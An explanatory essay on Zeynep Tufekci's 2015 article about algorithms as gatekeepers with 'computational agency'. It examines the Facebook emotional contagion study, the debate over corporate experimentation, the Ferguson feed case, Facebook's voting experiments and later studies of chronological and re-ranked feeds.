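# Zeynep Tufekci's "Algorithmic Harms Beyond Facebook and Google" and the idea of computational agency

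## The Facebook experiment that led to the article

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci published "Algorithmic Harms Beyond Facebook and Google: Emergent Challenges of Computational Agency" in the Colorado Technology Law Journal in 2015. She argues that algorithms, meaning software that ranks, scores or selects people and content, have become gatekeepers with a kind of agency of their own. Tufekci worked as a computer programmer before moving to social science, and taught at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill when she wrote the article. She is now a professor at Princeton and a columnist for the *New York Times*.

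The article grew out of a dispute over a Facebook experiment. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them, to see whether the mood of what they read would change the mood of what they wrote. The results, published in a scientific journal in June 2014, caused an outcry. Much of the dispute was about what a Facebook feed had been like before the experiment.

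### How a ranked feed works

A news feed is the personal stream of posts that a social media platform shows each user. Most users get more posts from friends than they could read. Goel (2014) reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* that about 1,500 items were typically available per visit, of which Facebook displayed about 300.

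Software chooses which posts Facebook users see. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Facebook's Adam Mosseri (2018) lists the inventory of available posts, the signals (data points that can inform the ranking), the predictions (such as how likely the user is to comment on a post or share it) and a relevancy score for each post. The most relevant posts go to the top. An engineering post from Facebook (2021) gives the scale as more than 1,000 posts per user per day for over two billion users, and explains that the final score combines all the separate predictions.

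A toy version with invented numbers shows what aggregating involves. Suppose the score is

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

and the software has two posts to order for one user. The first is a cousin's wedding photo, with a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment. The second is a row about a local election, with a 10% chance of a like and a 12% chance of a comment. If a comment counts the same as a like, the wedding scores 0.32, the row scores 0.22, and the wedding comes first. If a comment counts five times as much, the wedding scores 0.40 and the row 0.70. The order flips, although no engineer has looked at either post and neither friend has done anything differently.

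The weights depend on the optimisation target, the measurable quantity that the company wants the feed to increase. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists the usual targets as session length, return visits per day, and engagement, meaning measured reactions such as likes, comments and shares. Companies choose these because they indicate attention, which companies sell to advertisers. Goel reported a similar but friendlier explanation from Facebook, that the feed gives people more of what they want, so they stay longer and see more ads.

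Companies constantly run A/B tests to find out which version of a feed does best, giving randomly chosen users different versions and comparing the results. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer cites a 2015 estimate that a Facebook user is a subject in about ten experiments at any given time.

### The emotional contagion study

The 2012 experiment was one of these tests. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, present it as a test of whether posts with emotional content are more engaging. Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook; Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University during the study. Their scientific question was about emotional contagion, the passing of a mood from one person to another. Laboratory studies had found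 it between people who met face to face, but nobody had shown experimentally that text alone, written for no reader in particular, could pass on a mood.

A word-counting program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. By that standard, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. In one experiment the researchers removed some of the positive posts from users' feeds, and in a parallel one they removed some of the negative posts. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. It stayed on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed at another visit. The control groups lost a matching share of posts, picked without regard to emotion. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the more than 122 million words that the users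 themselves wrote between 11 and 18 January.

| Posts removed from the feed | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 percentage points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 percentage points (d = 0.02) |

The *d* here is Cohen's *d*, the size of a difference measured in standard deviations, and these values are tiny. Kramer later put the effect at about one emotional word fewer per thousand. *In defense of Facebook*, by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2014), compares the largest effect to a treatment that makes the average American man a twentieth of an inch taller. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that, at Facebook's size, even *d* = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Both statements are true, since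 Yarkoni was describing the effect on any one person and Kramer the total effect a platform can have.

It is less clear whether anyone's mood changed. Yarkoni imagines a user who is about to post about an awesome day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has died, and decides not to post out of tact. The user need not feel any sadder. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry alone cannot explain their results, because removing negative posts also made people write *more* positive words. But tact would have the same effect, since users who saw no bad news would have less reason to hold back a cheerful post. The data therefore do not really distinguish tact from a change in mood.

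People whose feeds lost emotional posts also wrote less overall, a result that perhaps deserved more attention than it got. They wrote 96.7% as many words as the controls when positive posts were removed, and 99.7% as many when negative posts were removed. For a company that depends on user activity, a drop of about 3% in what people write probably matters more than a change in the tone of one word per thousand. The result also suggests that a feed tuned for engagement will tend to keep emotional posts in, whether or not anyone at the company has a view about emotions.

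### The outcry over consent

Most critics objected that Facebook had run a psychological experiment on people who had never agreed to it. The privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wondered on Twitter whether the experiment had killed anyone. The paper addressed consent in one sentence, which said that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, that every user accepts this policy when opening an account, and that this agreement constituted informed consent.

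In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule govern most academic research on people. They normally require informed consent and prior approval by an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to the subjects. Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes, and Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, requires authors to follow the rule, and in July 2014 its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an expression of concern. Verma defended the decision to print the paper but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Kramer had by then apologised for the way the paper described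 the research and for any anxiety it caused.

Another reason for the anger was that many users didn't know Facebook ranked their feeds. They thought the feed showed everything their friends posted, newest first. As Meyer points out in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, the experiment therefore looked to them like a much bigger departure from normal than it was.

Yarkoni's defence of Facebook started from the same fact. The feed had always been "a completely contrived environment", big websites ran experiments on their users every day, mostly to raise revenue, and in any case everybody tries to manipulate everybody, including mothers who want their children to eat broccoli. Punishing Facebook for publishing this study would only teach companies to keep their results to themselves. (Some observers think this has happened. The textbook Bit by Bit, in its section *Emotional Contagion*,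 reports the argument that companies went on experimenting and merely stopped talking about it.)

Tufekci found that defence alarming. She replied within days on the blog technosociology, in *Facebook and Engineering the Public* (2014). She accepted nearly all of Yarkoni's facts, but her complaint was that Facebook does this every day. Broadcasters and political campaigns once had to aim at rough categories such as the "soccer mom", which never really fitted anyone. A platform can model each person separately, which means "having answers without making it known you are asking", and then test nudges on random groups to see which work. She had little interest in whether Facebook published the results. If it never published again, its own researchers would miss out on journal articles, but the experiments would continue.

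### The conference and the journal issue

Five months later, on 4 December 2014, Yarkoni and Tufekci spoke at a one-day conference about companies that experiment on their users. The University of Colorado's Silicon Flatirons Center held it with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. The programme, Silicon Flatirons' *When Companies Study Their Customers* (2014), lists the two as the presenters on the opening panel, "A/B Testing and Manipulation Online: Should We Care?" The commenters included Rob Sherman, Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, and the journalist Kashmir Hill, who had reported that Facebook added the word "research" to its user agreement four months after the experiment.

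The law school's technology journal published five articles from the conference in volume 13, issue 2. The first is *Privacy and A/B Experiments* (2015), by the computer scientist Edward Felten. Yarkoni did not contribute one. The full reference for Tufekci's article is Zeynep Tufekci, "Algorithmic Harms Beyond Facebook and Google: Emergent Challenges of Computational Agency", 13 *Colorado Technology Law Journal* 203–218 (2015). At sixteen pages, it is short for a law journal article.

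### Meyer's case for testing

Meyer, who had spoken on a later panel about research ethics, wrote the issue's defence of experiments. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) calls what she thinks went wrong in the outcry the "A/B illusion". Her op-ed with Christopher Chabris, *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, defines it as the tendency to dwell on the risk, uncertainty and unequal power in a test of A against B, but ignore them when someone imposes A without a test.

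Her favourite example is about pensions. The head of a company worries that some employees are saving too little in the firm's retirement plan, and wonders whether they would save more if the annual letter told them what colleagues of their age put aside. Nobody will object if she sends everyone the old letter, or if she sends everyone the new one on a hunch. But if she sends each letter to half the staff and compares the results, people will object that she is experimenting on employees without their consent. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, argues that this objection makes no sense. If either letter is acceptable for everybody, then so is assigning the letters at random, and that is the only one of the three policies from which she can learn anything.

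On this view, Facebook was in the same position. Some earlier studies suggested that friends' cheerful posts make people feel worse about their own lives, others suggested that gloomy posts bring people down, and still others found no effect. The company already controlled how much of each kind people saw, without knowing the effects. Meyer thinks the altered feeds almost certainly stayed within the range a user would see over several months anyway. Declining to investigate, given such evidence of possible harm, would have been harder to defend.

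Meyer's argument seems largely right as an answer to the charge that the *test* was the scandal, but it is more limited than the op-ed's title suggests. She restricts it to low-risk tests that study a practice's effects on the people subject to it, and that could not yield valid results if those people knew. She thinks Kramer and colleagues should have sought outside review voluntarily and told the subjects afterwards. When the law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract money from customers, Meyer replied that her conditions already exclude such tests. Her later handbook chapter describes one. A casino company set some slot machines to keep 7% of the money players put in, while the others kept 5%. Players did not notice. The company moved all its machines to 7% and was more than $300 million better off a decade later.

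The larger limit is that randomly assigning people to A or B is acceptable only if both are acceptable to begin with. Meyer recognises this and gives the example of a feed that Facebook has configured to swing an election. The right response would be to stop using that feed, so measuring how well it works would be beside the point. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the everyday ranking is more like the pension letter or the rigged feed. Meyer leans towards the letter. In the handbook chapter she treats time on the site and engagement as reasonably good, if imperfect, proxies for what users enjoy, in which case a feed that maximises them plausibly serves both users and Facebook.

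Tufekci's reply to Yarkoni shows why she would not accept that. A test may be harmless to its subjects and still make the company better at steering people, who cannot see what it has learned. Outside review of experiments would not change this. Facebook tightened its internal review of research in October 2014, and later described a standing group of five employees who look at the difficult proposals. That process checks studies, but Facebook can also reorder the feeds of a billion people by changing how much a comment counts, without anyone calling the change a study. Meyer's argument compares testing A with imposing A, and barely addresses who should be allowed to impose it.

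## Why Tufekci says algorithms are gatekeepers with agency

Tufekci's article is about the power to impose a ranking in the first place. A gatekeeper is whoever or whatever decides which information, or which people, get through, so an editor is one and so is a recruiter. Tufekci's argument that software has joined them has five steps, some of which she put most clearly in talks and a book over the next two years:

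1. Companies and public bodies now use software to settle questions that have no correct answer, unlike a sum or a flight path.
2. The software settles them by pursuing an optimisation target that its owner chose.
3. Outsiders cannot see how it works, and it gives each person a different result, so nobody sees the whole.
4. The results are not always what the engineers intended.
5. The software therefore exercises a kind of judgement, which Tufekci calls computational agency.

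### Questions with no right answer

Tufekci explained the first step at length in a 2016 TED talk, *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*. Engineers have long used computers to fly planes and build bridges, and they can check the results because a bad bridge sways and falls. There is no similar way to check whether a company hired the right person or whether a user saw the right friend's update, questions she calls "subjective and open-ended and value-laden".

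One of Tufekci's examples, "Which convict is more likely to reoffend?", doesn't fit because it can be answered by waiting to see who reoffends. She relies on such an answer later in the same talk. An 18-year-old woman in Florida who had grabbed a child's bike and scooter was scored as high risk, while a man arrested for shoplifting who had two armed robbery convictions was not. Two years later, the news organisation ProPublica found that he had reoffended and she had not.

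The step still holds in a different form, though. ProPublica also found that the software wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, because Alexandra Chouldechova and other statisticians have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can meet both standards of fairness at once. Somebody has to choose which standard to use, and collecting more data won't settle that choice.

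There is no right answer to what a news feed should show, so the feed relies on an optimisation target instead. Facebook can only predict whether a user will engage with another baby picture, a sullen note from an acquaintance or an important but difficult news story, not compute whether the user *ought* to see it. In her 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which Nieman Reports excerpted as *How News Flows on Social Media*, Tufekci stresses that the company decides the criteria by which the feed sorts and filters.

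### The comparison with a newspaper

Diggit Magazine's *The algorithmic public sphere and democracy* summarises a passage on page 208 of Tufekci's article, where she compares a story in a newspaper with a story on Facebook. Fact-checkers, editors and copy-editors work on the newspaper story and are responsible for it, and everyone who buys the paper gets the same version. On Facebook, an algorithm invisibly edits what people see.

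Carroll (2017), in *Making News*, describes the older kind of gatekeeping. At the *New York Times*, section editors pitched their stories at a daily "Page One" meeting, colleagues questioned them, and by the end everyone knew what would be on the front page. In 2015, the year of Tufekci's article, executive editor Dean Baquet replaced the meeting with one about how to cover the day's biggest stories and promote them online.

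The comparison perhaps slightly overstates how far newspapers were held responsible for their choices. American courts have mostly refused to second-guess editors about what counts as news. Carroll cites a study of 1974 to 1984 in which people who sued the media for revealing private facts won 2.8% of their cases, compared with 12% for those who sued anyone else. But in an essay that The New Atlantis quotes, Tufekci points out that readers know the news is not neutral, and that media watchdogs and public editors try to hold news organisations to account. She argues that software companies, by contrast, would like people to believe that their algorithms *are* neutral.

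Facebook users who suspect that Facebook is hiding something from them have only their own feed as evidence, because each user sees a different one. Newspaper critics all see the same pages, so if an editor buries a story on page 17, a rival can point to it.

The outcry over the mood experiment had already shown that many users were unaware that Facebook ranked what they saw. In a study published in 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them (62.5%) did not know about the ranking. The researchers then showed participants what their friends had posted alongside what Facebook had displayed. Participants were most upset to find posts from close friends and family missing, and some had assumed that those friends were leaving them out on purpose. The sample was small, and even if the researchers had drawn it at random, the true share could plausibly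 be anywhere from 47% to 76%. The shock seems to have worn off, since most participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before when the researchers asked again some months later.

Ignorance of how recommendation algorithms work can be remedied. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on these algorithms, people too readily assume they are black boxes, when researchers know a lot about how they operate. But that knowledge is mostly about the general method, so even someone who knows the scoring formula can't say what a neighbour saw this morning.

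### Errors that nobody answers for

On pages 209–210, Tufekci describes software that infers from a person's clicks whether they are male or female, gay or straight, happy or depressed, religious or not. The inference may be wrong, or it may be right about something the person never disclosed or doesn't know yet. In either case, she argues, nobody can be held responsible, because no outsider can see how the software arrived at it.

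Diggit Magazine illustrates the wrong guesses with a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who predicted personal traits from Facebook likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had links to explicitly gay groups, which shows how little the model depended on obvious clues, though the magazine takes it as a sign of how easily such software errs. So the study is much better evidence for Tufekci's other worry, that software can work out what people have chosen to keep private.

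In the TED talk, Tufekci adds mistakes that no human would make. IBM's Watson system, which beat the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. She also cites the stock market crash of May 2010, in which automatic selling set off more automatic selling and wiped out a trillion dollars of value in 36 minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day. The crash is the better example of a result that no engineer intended, because each selling program may have been doing exactly what its makers built it to do.

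### What "computational agency" means

Tufekci returns to the title's term, "computational agency", near the end of the article, when she discusses an experiment in which Facebook increased turnout at the 2010 US elections. If the company had meant to favour one candidate and had published nothing, she writes, "the algorithmic gatekeeping enabled through computational agency would have been virtually unnoticeable" (p. 216). In that example, the intention is Facebook's, but the software decides what to show to each of millions of people without anyone at the company going through the cases. Computational agency is best understood as this capacity of software to make consequential judgements that its makers did not specify case by case.

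This claim is fairly modest, because none of the five steps requires software to be conscious, intend anything or understand what it is doing. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses "agency" in a similarly narrow sense, and expressly sets aside consciousness and moral agency. Sociologists who follow Bruno Latour use an even weaker definition, counting anything that makes a difference to a situation as an actor, even a speed bump. A speed bump would not have agency in Tufekci's sense, because it does the same thing to every car and the people who laid it knew what it would do.

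### Beyond Facebook and Google: a hiring system

The "beyond" in the title refers to gatekeeping outside social media and search. Tufekci (2016), in *Computational Social Science as Gatekeeper*, lists hiring, firing, healthcare, investment and education, and notes that governments use algorithms for purposes from policing to infrastructure. Courts and parole boards use them too. In the TED talk, she describes a Wisconsin man, sentenced to six years for evading the police, who wanted to know how software had calculated his risk score. The company that made the software refused to let anyone challenge the algorithm in open court.

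Defendants and job applicants assessed by algorithms are worse off than Facebook users, whom the company at least wants to keep. A defendant cannot switch to another system, and a job applicant is not the customer, since the employer buys the software.

Tufekci works through the example of hiring in the talk. A company has records on its past employees and marks some of those employees as high performers, for example because they got good reviews and stayed. A machine-learning program searches the records for the combination of details that best separates the high performers from the rest. Nobody specifies which details matter. The program then scores each applicant by resemblance to the high performers, and the company interviews the applicants with the highest scores.

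Suppose that employees who became depressed tended to get worse reviews or to leave. The records never mention depression, but it may leave traces. A friend of Tufekci's had built a system that predicted depression from social media data months before any symptoms. If the hiring program has data of that kind, it will mark down people who show those traces, because doing so improves its predictions.

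The company might never notice, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 applicants, half women and half men, 100 will become depressed within two years, 50 of each sex. The company shortlists 200 people. If depression made no difference, about 20 of the 100 would be shortlisted, but only two women and two men are. The other 196 places are also split equally between the sexes, so the company would find no sign of sex discrimination if it checked. Yet applicants who will become depressed had a 4% chance of being shortlisted, while everyone else had a chance of nearly 22%. Nobody can discover this by comparing ill applicants with healthy ones, because none of them is ill yet.

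If a rejected applicant asks for the reason, the company can print the program's calculations, which may combine thousands of small adjustments, but the phrase "higher risk of depression" appears nowhere in them. How hard a decision is to explain depends on which software the company bought, since a simple points system with ten entries would be easy to explain. Tufekci once described the problem to a senior manager at a conference on such systems and asked what safeguards her firm had. The manager said, "I don't want to hear another word about this," and walked away.

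The depression case is hypothetical, but a 2015 report to which Tufekci contributed, and which Vieth and Bronowicka condensed as *Ethics of Algorithms*, mentions that real hiring systems found people with short commutes are less likely to quit. Using this pattern to choose employees could be harmful because where people can afford to live has a lot to do with class and race.

Experience won't necessarily correct such a system. A company finds out when it has hired a bad candidate but not when it has rejected an excellent one, and the rejected person leaves no performance record that could be used to train the next version. In *Drowning In Big Data*, Grafanaki (2017) complains more generally that predictive algorithms ignore outliers and rely on the future resembling the past.

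Tufekci acknowledges that people were flawed gatekeepers. At one of her first programming jobs, her managers would take her to lunch at four in the afternoon. She later realised that they wanted her out of sight because they hadn't told their superiors they had given a serious job to a teenage girl in jeans. She accepts that software may be less biased than managers in some ways.

### How much of this needs software?

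Much of the argument would apply to any large bureaucracy. Admissions offices and welfare departments settled questions with no right answer long before computers, and plenty of officials have worked to a target that somebody else chose. Software differs in degree because it measures the target so closely. Grafanaki argues that newspaper editors used to have some freedom because they didn't know exactly which articles people read. They could run popular stories to pay for ones they thought mattered. Once every click is recorded, unpopular stories are much harder to defend. A clerk can also quietly ignore a target when it seems stupid, but a program has only the target to go on unless someone builds in other criteria.

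Government offices can also be opaque, for example when they decide benefits claims, but a court can question an official, and officials sometimes talk to journalists. Caseworkers also give different people different results, but only software could compose a separate front page for each of a billion people every morning. This removes the common page that a newspaper's critics relied on.

Bureaucracies often produce unintended results too. Schools that the government judges by test scores end up teaching to the test, but the teachers know they are doing it. In the hiring example, nobody at the company or the software firm ever thought "avoid people who might become depressed". The rule exists only in the program. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so it would not normally contain such a rule unless one of them had thought of it. This part of Tufekci's argument therefore depends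 on machine learning in particular.

Markets also produce outcomes that nobody chose. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) suggests that machine learning resembles both bureaucracies and markets, because it sorts people into classes as a bureaucracy does and allocates things by adjusting itself as a market does. This comparison helps show what is new about Tufekci's gatekeepers. In a bureaucracy, somebody sets the target, and the officials who apply the rules can be asked about them. A market has no overall target and no such officials. Facebook can choose what its feed maximises and leave software, rather than officials, to work out what that means for each user.

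## Whether feed ranking has the effects Tufekci feared

Tufekci feared that a company whose software ranks the news could bury an important story, or tilt an election, without anyone noticing. Her main example of a buried story is the aftermath of the police killing of Michael Brown, a black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, on 9 August 2014. The evidence for this example is mostly what a few people saw in their own feeds. For elections, she relies on Facebook's 2010 turnout experiment, a randomised trial with 61 million people that did not test ranking.

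### Ferguson and the Ice Bucket Challenge

On the evening of 13 August, after several days of protests, the Ferguson police came out in armoured vehicles, with snipers pointing guns at the crowd. Officers arrested two reporters who were charging their phones in a McDonald's. Tufekci followed about a thousand people on Twitter, which still showed posts newest first, and Ferguson soon dominated her feed. She then checked Facebook, where she had a broadly similar set of friends. "Nada, zip, nada," she wrote the next day, in a post that The New Atlantis quotes. Her Facebook feed was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves pouring cold water over their heads to raise money for research into the nerve disease ALS.

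Tufekci's explanation, in a book excerpt published by Nieman Reports, is that people do not "like" news of a death. The Like button was the main signal Facebook took from its users, and until 2016 they had no other quick way to react. Even friends who cared a great deal about Ferguson didn't want to "like" posts about it, and many didn't know what to say in a comment. The Ice Bucket Challenge was easy to like, and the ranking also favored its videos and the tagging of friends to go next. The ranking could therefore keep the protests out of the feed without anyone at Facebook intending it.

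A small difference in likes can grow quickly, because posts with fewer likes are shown to fewer people and so get fewer new likes. In an invented example, a protest story and a charity story start with 1,000 views each, and 2% of viewers like the protest story while 10% like the charity story. The software then divides each further batch of 2,000 views between the stories in proportion to their likes from the previous batch.

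| Batch | Views of the protest story | Views of the charity story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 333 | 1,667 |
| 3 | 77 | 1,923 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,984 |

The charity story is five times as likeable, but by the fourth batch it has about 125 times as many views. The calculation does not account for how important anyone thought either story was. It also penalizes a story that falls behind more than the real feed does, since such a story can never catch up in this example.

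By the next morning, posts about Ferguson dominated Tufekci's Facebook feed, and many of them dated from the night before. She guessed that the software had moved them up as more people engaged with them. The account in Nieman Reports leaves out these morning posts, which show that in her own case the news was delayed by some hours rather than hidden.

### How strong the Ferguson evidence is

Tufekci's best evidence is that when she tried at the time to override the ranking and get a chronological feed, she found that some of her friends had been talking about Ferguson. The same friends and posts were available in both feeds, so the ranking must have made the difference, at least for her. Pew Research Center's *Where was Ferguson in my Facebook feed?* confirms that a number of journalists and commentators noticed a similar gap, but people whose feeds looked normal had little reason to write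 about them.

The figures for Facebook as a whole are harder to interpret. Digiday's *Why Facebook is for ice buckets, Twitter is for Ferguson* used data from SimpleReach, an analytics company that works with about 1,000 publishers. The average Ferguson article got 256 referrals from Facebook, compared with 2,106 for the average ice bucket article. But Zuckerman (2014) points out in *Self-segregation on social networks and the implications for the Ferguson, MO story* that publishers put out roughly eight times as many articles about Ferguson, so each subject got about 3.5 million referrals in total.

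Zuckerman treats a referral as an appearance on a user's screen. In web analytics the word usually means a visit that starts from a link, in which case the gap partly reflects what people chose to click. The same data also fit the Like explanation rather badly. Ferguson articles averaged 518 likes, shares and comments, against 796 for ice bucket articles, so people were reacting to them a good deal. (None of this covers friends' own videos, which were what filled the feed.)

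Tufekci's other evidence is an internal Facebook document that leaked to the *Guardian* in May 2016, during a separate row about political bias, and that Facebook then released. By her account, it compared trends in August 2014 and showed that the Ice Bucket Challenge had overwhelmed the news feed while Ferguson trailed. She rightly calls this indirect confirmation, because the document doesn't show how much of the difference was due to ranking. Facebook (2014) counted more than 28 million people who had posted, commented on or liked something about the challenge by 17 August. In a random sample of 100,000 American users' public timelines, 3,250 had something about Ferguson between 9 and 20 August, according to a *USA Today* story that survives as sia.az's *Facebook talked ice buckets twice as much as Ferguson*. With so many people taking part in the challenge, a chronological feed would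 have been full of it too.

There are many other possible explanations. Zuckerman notes that Facebook was hard to search for breaking news, and that its users mostly connected with friends, whereas Twitter users could start following a stranger in Ferguson within seconds. He also cites an estimate that 75% of white Americans had entirely white social networks, so many white users may have had few friends posting about Brown. A survey by Pew and Rutgers found that people were about half as likely to raise a controversial topic on social media as face to face, unless they thought their friends agreed with them. Ranking could still have contributed, since a feed that rewards popular posts would amplify all of these effects, but they make it very hard to say how much it added.

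In *Automated Trouble*, Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021) turn this difficulty into a general objection. They collected reports of harms on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter from 2018 and 2019, and cite Tufekci's article among the literature on damage to democracy. They write that the link between algorithm and harm "is often unclear". They attribute harms to "socio-technical assemblages", meaning the software together with the platform's design, the company's commercial interests, what users do and the surrounding circumstances.

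The Ferguson case fits that description well. Facebook's Like button expressed only approval, the company wanted a cheerful site, and users were being tactful. But Tufekci makes much the same point herself, attributing the result to the algorithm combined with the signals Facebook let its users send. The objection is stronger against the short version of her argument, in which an algorithm hid the protests, than against the long one. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith also worked from published reports of harm, so they could classify the mechanisms but not measure the size of the effects, which requires experiments.

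### The 2010 voting experiment

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message about voting at the top of the news feed for nearly every adult American who visited the site. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe three randomly chosen groups:

- About 60 million people saw a "social" message. It had a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so.
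- About 611,000 people saw the same message without the friends' pictures.
- About 613,000 people saw no message.

The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records rather than relying on people's own reports. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message than among those who saw nothing (standard error 0.17). The message without faces made no measurable difference. For each close friend who had received the social message, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The total of 340,000 is about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

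Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and estimated that it produced about 270,000 extra votes in total. The direct effect was 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), and was distinguishable from chance only after the researchers controlled for who had voted in 2010. The effect is probably real, but the exact number of votes is uncertain.

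The effect also came from a message that Facebook wrote, fixed above the feed and showed to almost everyone, so no software ranked it against other posts. Caplan and boyd (2016), in *Who Controls the Public Sphere in an Era of Algorithms?*, nevertheless describe the result as something Facebook achieved by "manipulating their algorithms" and adding features such as the button. A newspaper that printed "Vote today" across its front page would be doing roughly the same thing, but without the friends' faces, which seem to have produced most of the effect.

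The 2012 version came slightly closer to testing the feed, because Jones and colleagues tested the banner at the top separately from stories lower down reporting that a friend had voted. Those stories, which competed with everything else in the feed, had an estimated effect on turnout of 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.26, and no detectable effect on the viewers' close friends. But the experiment varied only whether such stories could appear, not where the software ranked them.

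The experiment does support Tufekci's worry about a company that chooses who gets the message, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain called "digital gerrymandering". Suppose, with invented percentages, that the 340,000 extra voters of 2010 had split 52 to 48 between the parties. One party would have gained a net 13,600 votes nationwide. Suppose instead that Facebook had shown the message to only half of its users, picked so that 80% of the extra voters favoured one party. Even with half as many extra voters, that party's net gain would have been 102,000 votes. There is no evidence that Facebook did anything like this.

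### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested ranking much more directly. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they gave randomly chosen participants a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left the rest with the usual one. More than 20,000 people on each platform consented to take part.

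People given chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. But after three months, neither their political attitudes nor their hostility to the other party had detectably changed. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either, as Andrew Guess discusses in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a study the same collaboration published in July 2026, in which removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods did not measurably shift beliefs. The article's author worries that the platforms will use the study to clear themselves.

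The dispute is about what "the usual feed" was. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. *Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism with an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

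In the original study, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout, an ordinary ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match. It suggests that the criticism reduces the apparent benefit of ranking by perhaps half but doesn't reverse it.

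The criticism applies less to the findings on attitudes, because people in the two groups saw very different feeds for three months, whatever caused the difference, and still ended up with much the same opinions. But it supports Tufekci on another point, because the company changed what one half of the experiment was testing, and neither the date nor the effect of most of the 63 changes is publicly known.

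### The experiments on X

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (posted in 2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the ranking of one kind of post. Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they read, so the researchers did not need the company's help. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

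The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. Pushing hostile posts far down the feed cut one group's exposure to them by 91% compared with its control group. Afterwards, that group rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). A group shown extra hostile posts rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each of these changes, which occurred within a week, with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The intervals only just exclude zero, however, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts. People also reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but these no longer appeared in the final survey.

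So ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, and about three quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience of X. This is close to what Tufekci feared. But the study does not show that X's own ranking has this effect, because the researchers compared X's ranking with feeds they designed, not with an unranked feed.

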